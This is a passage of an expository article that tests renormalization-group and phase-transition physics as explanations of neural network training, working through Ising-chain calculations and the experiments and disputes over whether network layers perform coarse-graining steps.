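# Limits of renormalization-group and phase-transition physics for understanding neural network training

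## Coarse-graining, phase transitions and network training

Statistical physics is the study of how large numbers of simple parts, such as the atoms of a magnet, produce the behaviour of the whole. One of its methods, the renormalization group (RG), describes a single system at successively coarser scales and tracks how the description changes. Another part of the subject, the theory of phase transitions, deals with abrupt changes in a system's overall state, such as water boiling or a heated magnet losing its magnetism. A neural network also has many simple parts, often billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody designs its behaviour part by part. So physicists, and more recently AI safety researchers, have tried to use RG and phase-transition theory to explain what networks learn and when.

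Renormalization began in the 1940s as a way to remove infinities from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light. Its modern form owes most to Kenneth Wilson. His work explained why all simple fluids turn into gas with identical "universal characteristics" even though their molecules differ, a puzzle Phillips (2023) describes in *Fifty years of Wilsonian renormalization and counting*. The molecular differences don't matter because of how coarse-graining changes a description, which is easiest to see in a row of spins.

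### One RG step on a chain of spins

The one-dimensional Ising model is a row of spins, each either +1 or −1. The weight of an arrangement of spins is the product of a factor e^J for each pair of neighbours that agree and e^(−J) for each pair that disagree. The probability of an arrangement is its weight divided by Z, the sum of the weights of all arrangements. J is a coupling, a number that sets the strength of one kind of interaction. When J is large, as in a cold magnet, the row consists of long runs of equal spins, and when J is zero, the spins are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1.

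An RG step consists of coarse-graining, which eliminates the fine detail, and rescaling, which puts what remains back into the original form (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*).

To coarse-grain the chain, remove every second spin by adding up the weights for both of its values. Take a spin s with neighbours a and b. The sum of e^(Js(a+b)) over s = +1 and s = −1 comes to 2 cosh 2J if a and b agree, and to 2 if they disagree. Agreement between a and b therefore has the larger weight, exactly as if a direct coupling J′ joined them. The ratio of the two weights fixes the new coupling through e^(2J′) = cosh 2J, which a little algebra turns into

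tanh J′ = (tanh J)².

The remaining spins are two lattice spacings apart, so rescaling makes that distance the new unit of length and renumbers the spins. This gives an Ising chain of the same form, with J′ in place of J, and the step can be repeated. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, use this chain as their first example because the calculation needs no approximation, which is rare.

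Starting from J = 1, four steps give:

| Steps | Original spacings between survivors | tanh J | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.762 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.580 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.336 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.113 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The third column, tanh J, is the average product of two neighbouring spins in a long chain. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. At J = 1, neighbours in the original chain are strongly correlated, while spins sixteen places apart are almost uncorrelated. The procedure redescribes distant spins in the original chain as neighbours in a coarser one, and adds no information about the spins that remain.

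The path from 1 towards 0 is an RG flow, and J = 0 is a fixed point, a value that further coarse-graining leaves unchanged. Another fixed point is J = ∞, where all the spins agree however many are removed. Close to zero, one step replaces J by roughly J², so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. A coupling that shrinks in this way is called irrelevant at that fixed point. Close to infinity, it is easier to follow e^(−2J), the weight of a disagreeing pair relative to an agreeing one. Each step roughly doubles this quantity, and because it grows, it is called relevant. At J = 5 only about one pair of neighbours in 22,000 disagrees, yet fourteen steps are enough to bring the average product of neighbours down to 0.23.

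"Relevant" and "irrelevant" are technical terms for growth and shrinkage under a particular coarse-graining, near a particular fixed point. They don't indicate what people should care about. Mehta and Schwab caution that in machine learning tasks such as classification, what is relevant depends on the problem.

Larger models have many couplings, and a step changes all of them together. Near a fixed point, physicists sort the directions in the space of couplings by whether deviations along them grow (relevant), shrink (irrelevant) or, in a few cases, do neither (marginal). If most directions are irrelevant, systems that start with very different details end up close to the same fixed point, and only the few relevant couplings still distinguish them. This is called universality, and it resolves the puzzle about fluids because the molecular differences between two fluids lie along irrelevant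 directions. For the same reason, a fluid at its critical point belongs to the same universality class as a certain kind of magnet.

The chain is also unusual in staying local, meaning that each variable still interacts mainly with those near it. Each spin has two neighbours both before and after the step. This already fails in the first step on a square lattice, where removing a spin couples its four former neighbours to one another, including across the diagonals, and adds a coupling among all four. The next step produces more couplings. Physicists have to drop most of these terms, which is safe only if the dropped terms are small. According to Greenspan and colleagues, a well-defined scheme suppresses the longer-range interactions at large scales. Without such a guarantee, the coarse description may be more complicated than the fine one.

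Separation of scales is a related property that matters most for anyone who wants assurances about a system. It holds when fine details can vary without changing the coarse behaviour by more than a known bound. Scales separate in steel, so an engineer can design a bridge without quantum mechanics. It is an open question whether they separate in a trained network.

### What counts as a phase transition

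The strict definition of a phase transition starts from the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total weight of a set of states. The set with the lowest free energy has the most weight, so a large system spends nearly all its time in that set. A set can have the most weight because its individual states have high weights or because it contains many states, and phase transitions come from competition between these two effects.

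The Ising chain is the simplest example of this competition. If all the spins are equal, flipping every spin to the right of some point creates one break and multiplies the weight by e^(−2J), which is very small when J is large. But a chain of N spins has N − 1 places for the break. However large J is, a long enough chain has enough places to outweigh this penalty, and the order is lost. The infinite chain therefore has no phase transition at any finite J.

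On a square lattice, by contrast, flipping a patch of spins raises the energy along the patch's whole boundary. A boundary of length ℓ multiplies the statistical weight by e^(−2Jℓ), while the number of possible boundary shapes through a given place grows roughly like 3^ℓ at most. For large enough J, the drop in weight outweighs the growing number of shapes at every length, and the order survives. The exact threshold is J = ½ ln(1 + √2), about 0.4407.

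Physicists tell the two phases apart using an order parameter, a measured quantity that takes different values in different phases. For a magnet, it is the magnetisation, the average spin. On an infinite square lattice with no outside field, the magnetisation is exactly zero at J = 0.44 and about 0.75 in one direction or the other at J = 0.45.

A phase transition in the strict sense is a change at which the free energy, or one of its derivatives, becomes discontinuous in the limit of infinite size. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the first derivative jumps. Liquid and vapour are separate sets of states, and the boiling point is where the set with the lower free energy changes from one to the other. In a second-order transition, the first derivative is continuous but the second is not. The square lattice has a second-order transition, in which its magnetisation rises steeply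 from zero without jumping. At its transition point, correlations extend over all distances.

Phase transitions are defined in the limit of infinite size because finite systems change smoothly. For a finite number of spins, Z is a finite sum of positive, smooth exponentials of J, so log Z and all its derivatives are smooth too. Kadanoff's *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) gives the general result, the "extended singularity theorem", which states that sharp changes can occur only in infinitely large systems. The water in a kettle has finitely many molecules, so strictly it never undergoes a phase transition. But with some 10^25 molecules to the litre, the rounding of the transition is far too slight to measure. Neural networks are much smaller, so one has to check whether they are large enough for the idealisation to be useful.

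A crossover is a change between two regimes that stays smooth however large the system is, but it can look like a phase transition. In a chain of 1,000 spins at coupling J = 5, all the spins agree about 96% of the time, and an observer with only this chain would reasonably report an ordered magnet. A chain of a million spins at the same coupling has about 45 breaks, where neighbouring spins disagree. The heat capacity can also mislead. For each pair of neighbours it equals J²/cosh²J, which peaks at 0.44 near J = 1.2. A peak in the heat capacity is a standard sign of a transition, but this one has the same height and width in a chain of ten spins as in a chain of ten billion.

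Finite-size scaling distinguishes the two cases. The test is to measure the same change in systems of several sizes and check whether it sharpens at the rate the theory predicts. On a square lattice, doubling the side halves the range of J over which the change occurs and multiplies the peak response of the magnetisation to a weak external field by about 3.4. For a first-order transition, the range shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of spins, so doubling the side cuts it to a quarter. For a crossover, the range approaches a fixed width as the system grows.

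Machine-learning researchers often use "phase transition" more loosely, for any steep change in a measure of performance. This is fine as a description, but a steep curve from one network of one size cannot show a transition in the physicist's sense or justify applying the physicist's predictions. Applying them requires identifying the quantity that plays the part of system size (perhaps the network's width or the number of training examples) and showing that the change sharpens as that quantity grows.

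### Training, and two programs to explain it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, usually arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and passes them to the next layer. The weights in these sums make up most of the parameters. Training starts with random parameter values and uses a formula called the loss to measure how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. An algorithm called gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually with a new random batch of examples at each step. The resulting network performs well on the examples and, with luck, on new inputs, but training does not explain how it does so.

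This picture lacks two features of the Ising chain. The first is a notion of distance, which the chain has because its spins stand in a row. The parameters of a network have no obvious arrangement in space. The second is equilibrium, in which each arrangement of the spins has a definite probability. Gradient descent traces a path that may end before anything like equilibrium sets in. Each of the two programs has to supply what is missing before it can apply its physics.

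The first program applies RG to interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals how it produces its outputs. In 2025 PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation since renamed Principles of Intelligence, published a roadmap for it. Lauren Greenspan, a former theoretical high-energy physicist, wrote the text and developed the ideas with Dmitry Vaintrob, Lucas Teixeira and others at the organisation. The roadmap separates two uses of renormalization. In "implicit" renormalization, the network keeps some structure and discards the rest as it learns from data or processes an input, and RG would serve as the theory of that process. In "explicit" renormalization, a researcher renormalizes a trained network to get a description coarse enough for people to understand. Greenspan and her colleagues hope that explicit renormalization can follow the scales that implicit renormalization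 has already laid down. *Renormalization Redux*, a companion post, explains that an input can reach the same output through a huge number of interacting pathways inside a network, and that renormalization would cancel the noise and leave the meaningful pathways.

Greenspan and eleven co-authors developed the agenda in their 2026 paper on scale-aware interpretability. Their example of implicit renormalization is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step, with the noise level as the scale. Their example of explicit renormalization is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into a dictionary of features. A small dictionary may have one feature for "scientist", which splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. They call for methods that find a network's natural scales, rank its features by relevance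 at each scale, and bound, or at least warn about, the effect of what a coarse description leaves out.

Greenspan and colleagues use renormalization as a source of questions and of possible failures to look for, and do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory. They offer several candidates for the missing notion of distance: neighbouring pixels or words in the input, links in a graph of the data, or a measure of similarity between internal representations. They warn that if the choice is badly wrong, coarse-graining could produce "cryptic or highly nonlocal" descriptions. The roadmap similarly predicts "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence". In 2026 the organisation set up a research division for this kind of work. Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID* describes it as three teams using statistical physics to build foundations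 for interpretability. A follow-up post from PIRAMID describes a small team that expects some of its bets to need revision.

The second program rests on singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same function. SLT's equilibrium distribution is the Bayesian posterior, which gives every parameter setting a probability that depends on how well it fits the data, instead of selecting one final setting. These probabilities have the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann weights of the Ising chain, so each region of parameter space has a free energy that balances fit against a measure of complexity. As data accumulate, the posterior can shift from one region to another in a phase transition. Researchers disagree about how these transitions of the posterior relate to the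 sudden changes seen during gradient descent.

*Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview in episode 31 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, introduces SLT as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks. Murfet, a mathematician, did much to bring SLT to the attention of AI alignment researchers. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) explains the motive by comparison with steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. The research program aims to relate training data to the structures that form inside a model, and to use that knowledge for interpretability and alignment.

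### Four objections

The roadmap drew a short sceptical comment from a reader, Charlie Steiner, who has a PhD in condensed matter physics and writes independently about how AI systems could learn human values. Steiner found the idea interesting but doubted that it would work out, for four reasons:

1. RG is of little help in going backwards, because many different small-scale laws can lead to the same coarse-grained law.
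2. Large networks probably go through a great many phase transitions, so there may be no single one, from "naive" to "naughty", that a simple model could capture.
3. Many important changes in a network might not show up as phase transitions at all.
4. The design of some architectures deliberately mixes information from many scales, which makes them hard to analyse with RG, and full attention layers, in which every position in a text can draw on every other, might be an example.

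The comment is a few sentences long and contains no calculations. It is useful because each of its four points identifies an assumption made in the physics of the Ising chain, and because there is evidence on all four.

The roadmap team replied in the same thread, first distinguishing two styles of renormalization. High-energy physicists use RG mainly to map how theories at different scales are related. Condensed matter physicists more often start from a particular material and average away its details until they have a description they can work with. The team suspected that Steiner had the second style in mind, and wrote that reversing the flow had never been their goal.

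## Are a network's layers steps of coarse-graining?

Implicit renormalization is the name in Greenspan's roadmap for an older idea, that each layer of a network might carry out one RG step. The early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and the later ones to whole objects, and RG also moves from fine detail to coarse structure. Mehta and Schwab gave the idea its best-known form in 2014, with what they called an exact mapping between RG and deep learning. The mapping is correct, but it holds for any network of the right type, whatever that network has learned. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether training produces anything like RG. Experimenters have found a resemblance at large scales and clear differences elsewhere.

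### The 2014 mapping

The physics half of the mapping starts from a lattice of visible spins, v. Each arrangement has the weight e^(−H(v)), where the function H, the Hamiltonian, gives the arrangement's energy. For the Ising chain, H is −J times the sum of the products of neighbouring spins. On most lattices nobody can sum out spins exactly, so in the 1970s Leo Kadanoff and colleagues devised an approximate method, variational RG:

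1. Add a smaller set of hidden spins, h, and couple them to the visible ones through a function T(v,h) with adjustable parameters.
2. Sum over the visible spins to get a Hamiltonian H′ for the hidden ones: e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − H(v)).
3. Adjust the parameters of T until the free energy of the hidden spins is as close as possible to that of the visible spins.
4. Treat the hidden spins as the visible spins of the next round.

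The step is exact if T satisfies the "trace condition", Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v. Then e^T is the probability of each hidden arrangement given the visible one, so T defines a rule, possibly partly random, for setting the coarse spins from the fine ones. Removing every second spin from a chain meets the condition, because the rule copies the remaining spins. Replacing each 2 × 2 block with a single spin set by majority vote, with a coin toss for ties, also meets it.

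The machine-learning half is the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network of two-valued units that Geoffrey Hinton and others used in the 2000s to build some of the first deep networks. One layer of visible units holds the data, and a second layer consists of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but there are no connections within a layer. The energy function

E(v,h) = Σ bⱼhⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σ cᵢvᵢ

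gives each joint arrangement a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)). Training adjusts the weights w and the biases b and c so that the visible units, taken on their own, follow the distribution of the data as closely as possible. The measure of closeness is the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the data, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. The data have no labels, so this is unsupervised learning. To make a deep network, one trains an RBM, uses its hidden values as data for a second RBM, and so on.

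Mehta and Schwab join the two halves with one equation:

T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v).

Here H is the Hamiltonian of the data, which is minus the logarithm of each example's probability, up to a constant. Substituting this T into Kadanoff's second step cancels H and leaves e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(−E(v,h)). The right-hand side is the machine's weight for the hidden arrangement h, so the coarse-grained Hamiltonian is the same function as the Hamiltonian of the hidden units.

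With this T, the sum Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) equals the RBM's weight for v divided by the data's weight for v. If the RBM reproduces the data perfectly, this ratio is the same for every v, and adding a constant to E makes it 1. The trace condition then holds, so the RBM corresponds to an exact RG step.

The first of these results does not depend on training. For any E, the equation defines a T, and the rest follows from that definition. As Mehta and Schwab point out, the argument does not use the form of E, so it applies to every Boltzmann machine, including those with connections within a layer. It also applies to a machine with random weights. The second result does depend on training, but it concerns how well the visible units match the data and does not establish what the hidden units represent. The two fields also approximate differently, since Kadanoff's method minimises a gap in free energy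 and RBM training minimises a relative entropy.

### The dispute over the trace condition

The first public argument about the mapping was about an incorrect equation in the 2014 paper, which stated that the visible and hidden free energies are equal if and only if the trace condition holds. The condition does guarantee that they are equal, but *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) showed with a counterexample that they can also be equal when it doesn't hold.

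A two-spin example shows how the free energy can stay the same while the distribution changes. At first there is only a visible spin, which is +1 or −1, each with weight 1, so the total weight is 2. A hidden spin is then added, and each joint arrangement gets weight 0.881 if the visible spin is +1 and 0.119 if it is −1, whatever the hidden spin does. The four weights still add up to 2, so the free energy is unchanged, but the visible spin is now +1 about 88% of the time instead of 50%. Lin and Tegmark's general version works for any system and keeps the free energies equal even as an external magnetic field varies. A scheme can therefore give the right magnetisation and still be a bad model of the data.

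Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, accepted the example but denied that it affected the mapping. They called the "if and only if" a typo and said they had never claimed that equal free energies were enough. They also quoted a warning from Kadanoff's group that a good free energy does not guarantee good derivatives. The mapping relies on the stronger trace condition, which the counterexample violates. In the two-spin case, the sum of e^T over the hidden spin is 1.76 when the visible spin is +1 and 0.24 when it is −1. Equal free energies require only that these average to 1, which they do, but the trace condition requires each to equal 1.

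They were right on this point, but Lin and Tegmark added a second objection in a revised version of their paper. They argued that satisfying the trace condition doesn't make something an RG either. Any two systems that don't interact satisfy it, so by that standard a system could count as a renormalized version of a completely unrelated one.

This objection stands, and a simple Boltzmann machine illustrates it. Suppose the visible units are connected to one another with the Ising couplings, and the hidden units are connected to nothing. The visible units then reproduce the Ising data perfectly and the trace condition holds, while each hidden unit takes its value at random. This meets the mapping's definition of an exact RG step, yet the coarse spins carry no information about the fine ones. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020) make the same point more generally in *Is Deep Learning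 a Renormalization Group Flow?*. They multiply the correct distribution of the visible spins by the correct distribution of the hidden spins. The product satisfies every equation that Mehta and Schwab use to link the two sides, even though the layers are uncorrelated.

A restricted Boltzmann machine can't fail in quite this way. Its visible units have no direct connections, so its hidden units must carry whatever correlations the model reproduces. But RG also requires the hidden units to keep the long-range correlations and drop the short-range ones, and relative entropy doesn't distinguish between the two. In Ising data, the short-range correlations are also stronger.

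Lin and Tegmark concluded more broadly that renormalization is a special case of supervised learning. A physicist who coarse-grains has already decided what to predict. To predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, for example, the physicist can keep the temperature and ignore the individual molecules. In Lin and Tegmark's toy model, images are random fields whose energy has one term for brightness, one for the gradient of brightness, one for its curvature and so on. Averaging over 2 × 2 blocks, with a suitable rescaling, multiplies the brightness coefficient by 4, leaves the gradient coefficient unchanged and divides the curvature coefficient by 4. A classifier can therefore coarse-grain and lose little if the classes of image differ in the first two coefficients, but coarse-graining destroys the information it needs if they differ only in fine texture.

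The 2014 algebra is still correct, and a good RBM might still do something like RG, but the claim that stacking RBMs is the same thing as RG does not hold. Lin and Tegmark acknowledged that the choice of name is partly semantic, and that the real test is whether ideas such as fixed points give any concrete insight into learning algorithms.

### What trained machines do with Ising data

In one of their two examples, Mehta and Schwab built a network for the Ising chain by hand, taking each layer's couplings from the RG formula. They did not train the network, so the example shows only that a network can have the structure of RG. The network also ignores half of the visible spins, as they acknowledge.

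The second example was an experiment. They trained a stack of RBMs with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on tens of thousands of samples of a 40 × 40 Ising lattice at J = 0.408, slightly on the disordered side of the critical point. Each hidden unit learned to draw mainly on a compact patch of the layer below. These patches covered more of the original lattice in each successive layer, as blocks do in block-spin RG. Nothing in the network's design specified which spins were neighbours. The stack could rebuild the rough pattern of a whole sample from the 25 units in its top layer.

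The design did help in other ways, though. Each layer had a quarter as many units as the one below, the same ratio as in 2 × 2 blocking. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, and Mehta and Schwab set its strength to rule out all-to-all connections. If a hidden unit can draw on only a few spins, almost any compression method will favour strongly correlated spins, which in this magnet are neighbours. The evidence was also mostly pictures, and Mehta and Schwab did not check whether the hidden spins had the couplings that RG predicts.

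De Mello Koch and colleagues made the comparison more exact. They took 30,000 samples of a 32 × 32 lattice near the critical temperature and coarse-grained them in two ways. One was ordinary RG, averaging 2 × 2 blocks to go from 1,024 spins to 256 and then to 64. The other was a trained stack of RBMs with the same layer sizes. They then measured each coarse spin's correlation with every spin of the original lattice. With block averaging, each coarse spin correlates strongly with one patch of the lattice, and the trained stack gave similar patches.

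To compare the sizes of the patches, they multiplied these correlations at pairs of sites on the original lattice, averaged the products over all the coarse spins and plotted the result against the distance between the sites. Both curves fell roughly in a straight line and by a similar amount, about one part in ten thousand. The RBM curve sat at a different height, and they had no explanation for this. When they reduced a 48 × 48 lattice to 24 × 24, the RBM curve rose slightly at the largest distances, which suggests that some hidden units drew on more than one patch. This is decent evidence for local averaging, but the measure does not distinguish well between different patterns. In one of their controls, an artificial checkerboard of 16 × 16 squares gave much the same curve, although an RG step does not produce a checkerboard.

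A sharper test is to track temperature from layer to layer. The lattice has temperature T = 1/J when the basic interaction strength is set to 1, and its critical temperature is 2.269. Each RG step makes a magnet above this temperature effectively hotter and one below it effectively colder. De Mello Koch and colleagues stacked three RBMs, with layers of 4,096, 1,024, 256 and 64 units, and trained them on samples at the critical temperature. They then fed in samples at various temperatures and estimated the temperature of each layer's output.

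RG would cool samples at T = 2, but the first layer's output was close to the critical temperature. The second and third layers' outputs were far hotter than the first's and had the same temperature. Critical samples gave the same pattern. RG would heat samples at T = 2.7 at every step, but the third layer's output was cooler than the second's.

Their RG benchmark is rough. They expect the temperature itself to double at each step, but in the standard theory the distance from the critical temperature doubles, and only while that distance is small. They also give the benchmark's starting temperature as 2.7 in the text but as critical in a caption. The result at T = 2 doesn't depend on the benchmark, though, because the change is in the wrong direction. A defender could reply that the stack was trained only on critical data, or that its hidden units may not behave like an Ising magnet, in which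 case they have no well-defined temperature. Making the second reply would mean giving up the analogy, since an RG step on this magnet should produce approximately another magnet of the same kind. De Mello Koch and colleagues call their results encouraging overall, but say that this one calls into question whether layers correspond to RG steps.

### Running one machine in a loop

In other experiments, researchers apply a single RBM repeatedly. They set the visible units to some arrangement of spins, compute the hidden units from them, compute new visible units from the hidden ones, and repeat. In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) trained an RBM on Ising samples at temperatures from 0 to 6 and found that the temperature of the visible spins approached the critical value as they repeated this loop.

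This is striking because nobody had marked the critical temperature as special. But RG moves a magnet away from the critical temperature, whereas the loop approaches it from both sides. The loop also keeps the same number of spins, so it doesn't coarse-grain in any obvious sense.

*Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models* (2020) reproduces the effect for machines with no more hidden units than visible ones, and reports that the training data need not include samples near the critical temperature. On a 10 × 10 lattice, the loop settled at a magnetisation of about 0.65 wherever it started, adding disorder to ordered arrangements and order to random ones. The paper treats the loop as a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends only on the one before. Such chains commonly reach the same long-run behaviour from any starting point, which makes it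 unsurprising that the loop settles but doesn't explain why it settles near the critical temperature.

De Mello Koch and colleagues tested whether the final arrangements are critical. At the critical point, the correlation between two spins falls with distance r as r^(−2Δ), where Δ, the scaling dimension, is exactly 1/8. Doubling the distance therefore lowers the correlation by only 16%. The local energy, which depends on whether a spin agrees with its neighbours, has Δ = 1, so doubling the distance lowers its correlation by 75%. Spin correlations therefore probe the largest scales, while energy correlations probe smaller ones.

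They trained an RBM with 100 visible and 81 hidden units on 1.2 million samples, 20,000 at each of 60 temperatures, and compared its output with ordinary simulations of the Ising model:

| Quantity | Exact Δ | Simulated Ising samples | RBM loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 0.125 | 0.126 | slightly below 0.125 at T = 2.2, slightly above at T = 2.3 |
| Local energy | 1 | 1.02 ± 0.04 | no stable value |

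The simulations show that a 10 × 10 lattice is large enough to measure both numbers, so the RBM is responsible for the failure in the last row. Its arrangements look critical at long range but are wrong at short range. RG can tolerate some loss of short-range detail, but it changes that detail in a definite way and produces a coarser magnet. The loop's output is the same size as the original magnet and has the wrong local structure.

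### Relative entropy from layer to layer

The tests described so far concern Boltzmann machines, which few people use today. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *Towards quantifying information flows*, studied ordinary feedforward networks, in which each layer computes its values directly from the previous one. They used relative entropy to measure how far each RG step moves a magnet's distribution from the original, and how far each layer moves a network's distribution from the one at its input.

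For the Ising chain, they remove every second spin, as in the first section, and correct for the falling number of spins. They express the result as a fraction of the entropy of the same number of independent spins. Their formula gives 0.34, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.47 for the first four steps from J = 1. They prove that the curve for the chain always rises to a plateau. It follows from one of the identities in their appendix that the plateau's height is the fraction by which correlations lower the chain's entropy below that of independent spins. The coupling flows to zero under RG, so the procedure ends up comparing the original chain with independent spins.

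The networks for handwritten digits had 30 layers of 784 units, and those for small greyscale photographs had 15 layers of 1,024 units. Here too, the relative entropy rose quickly and then levelled off. In the trained networks, each layer closed about 30% to 50% of the remaining gap to the plateau. As the spread of the initial random weights increased, the plateau rose from 0.34 to 0.52 for the digits but fell from 0.60 to 0.36 for the photographs.

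The match between the curves is weak evidence that networks learn by RG. The network's curve had the same shape before training as after it, so the shape can't reflect anything the network learned. One would also expect a rise to a plateau from any process that moves away from its starting distribution and then settles down. The calculation treats each layer as a bell curve, so it measures little more than changes in the bell curve's width. The layers also kept the same number of units almost to the end, which makes the calculation tractable but leaves out the reduction in variables that defines coarse-graining.

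Erdmenger and colleagues had hoped that relative entropy would reveal critical points. Networks of this kind have a critical point at a certain spread of the initial weights, which affects how deep a trainable network can be. The relative entropy curves showed no sign of it. They also showed no sign of the critical point of the square-lattice Ising model, but there the approximation gave impossible negative values above the critical coupling, so only couplings below that point could be checked. Entropy doesn't jump at a second-order transition, so a plateau that measures entropy would be a poor detector in any case.

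They conclude that the link between layers and RG steps is "merely a structural analogy", one that any hierarchical probabilistic model shares. In RG, a fixed rule determines the new couplings from the old ones, whereas training changes a network's couplings in a way the analogy does not describe.

None of these experiments used text or a transformer, the architecture of current language models. In a magnet, the right procedure is clearly to average neighbouring spins, but De Mello Koch and colleagues note that for more general data it may be unclear what the right coarse-graining is, or even what counts as local. Some image networks coarse-grain by design, in "pooling" layers that replace each 2 × 2 block of values with its average. Because engineers put those layers there, they are little evidence of what the trained layers between them do.

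### Training a network to carry out RG

In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) asked what a network would have to optimise to find the variables that RG should keep. Their answer is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They divide the lattice into a small region, a buffer of spins around it, and the environment beyond the buffer. The hidden units receive input only from the region, and training sets their weights to maximise the mutual information between the hidden units and the environment.

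The Ising chain shows why this criterion picks out large-scale variables. At J = 1, take a region of two neighbouring spins, with the environment beginning four places away on either side. A hidden spin that copies one of the two has at least 0.08 bits of mutual information with the environment, while one that records only whether the two agree has about 0.004 bits. Knowing whether neighbours agree is almost useless for predicting anything far away, even though their agreement is the most obvious regularity in the chain. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) calculates the mutual information for the chain directly, so one can study the criterion in this model without training a network.

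On the square lattice, Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave the network a 2 × 2 region and one hidden unit. The unit weighted all four spins equally, which is Kadanoff's block spin. They then applied the procedure up to four times to 128 × 128 lattices, training new weights at each step. Lattices that began below the critical temperature became colder and those that began above it became hotter, as in real RG. The temperature separating the two flows matched the critical temperature to within 1%. Their estimate of the exponent for the growth of the correlation length was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

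Their second model is harder because its coarse variables look nothing like its fine ones. The model consists of all the ways to place dimers, each covering one link of a lattice, so that every site belongs to exactly one dimer. Physicists know from a mathematical argument that the right large-scale variables resemble electric fields, which depend on how the dimers line up across a region. The network learned these fields from samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added decoy spins, strongly coupled in pairs but unconnected to the dimers or to other pairs. The trained weights on the decoys were zero because a pair carries no information about anything beyond itself.

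A standard RBM trained on the dimer model to minimise relative entropy did not find the same variables. Its weight patterns were orthogonal to the correct ones, meaning that they had no overlap. Koch-Janusz and Ringel conclude that standard RBMs "do not generally perform RG", and say that this contradicts the 2014 claim. This is the most direct evidence on the question, because the two networks were of the same general type and differed in what they optimised. The Ising lattice is a weaker test, because averaging neighbours there is both a good way to compress the data and the correct RG step, so a machine that learns only to compress the data can also perform the RG step.

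The result also qualifies Lin and Tegmark's claim that RG is a form of supervised learning. Koch-Janusz and Ringel used no labels and did not specify in advance which variables mattered, but they did choose the criterion, which was how much information a variable carries about distant parts of the system. That criterion makes their method a form of RG. Their network is a tool for doing RG, and its success doesn't show that RG explains networks trained for other purposes. An image classifier keeps whatever helps to predict the label, which may be the shape of an animal or the fine texture of its fur.

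## Why coarse-graining cannot be run backwards

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network shows that a machine can learn to coarse-grain correctly. Steiner's first objection is that if many fine-grained laws lead to the same coarse law, we can't infer from a network's coarse law what the network is doing at the fine-grained level. The Ising chain is simple enough that we can work out exactly what a coarse description loses and why.

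### Undoing a step on the Ising chain

Removing every second spin from a chain changes the coupling from J to J′, where tanh J′ = (tanh J)². Squaring removes the sign of J, so J = 1 and J = −1 both give J′ = 0.66. Neighbouring spins tend to be equal at J = 1 and opposite at J = −1. In the second case the chain mostly alternates between +1 and −1, but every second spin of an alternating chain is the same, so the remaining neighbours tend to be equal in both cases. Someone who has only the remaining spins can't tell which chain they came from. A coarse chain with a negative J′ can't have come from any chain of this type, because the square of a real number is never negative.

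For positive J, the formula can be inverted by taking the square root of tanh J′. In practice, the coupling soon becomes too small to measure, because J = 1 falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ after six steps and 5 × 10⁻³¹ after eight. Estimating the coupling by averaging the products of neighbouring spins over a trillion independent pairs gives an error of about 10⁻⁶. After six steps, that measurement is compatible with every positive starting coupling up to about 1.1. Detecting the coupling that remains from J = 1 would take around 10¹⁵ pairs after six steps and more than 10⁶⁰ after eight, which exceeds the number of atoms in the Earth.

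This problem comes from sampling error, not from the formula. Repeated square roots shrink a relative error, so anyone who knew the sixth coupling to within 10% of its value could recover J = 1 to within 0.3%. But the error of a sample average doesn't shrink with the true value, so the relative error grows as the true value gets smaller.

Even knowing J exactly would not tell us the values of the removed spins. At J = 1, a removed spin between two surviving spins with the same value shared that value with 98% probability, but one between two surviving spins with opposite values was equally likely to be +1 or −1. About a fifth of the removed spins were between opposite values. We could easily fill the gaps with spins that have the right statistics, but recovering the original row is practically impossible.

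The chain therefore suffers three separate losses:

- **A many-to-one map.** Different fine-grained laws give exactly the same coarse law.
- **Loss of precision.** The coarse laws differ, but by less than anyone can measure.
- **Discarded variables.** The law may be known, but the particular values are gone.

Coarse-graining maps many microscopic systems to the same large-scale description. Better measurements make that description more precise, but they cannot be used to identify which system produced it. This many-to-one map gives physicists universality, but it is an obstacle for a safety researcher who wants to know which of several mechanisms produces a model's good behaviour.

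### Two ways to add on a clock face

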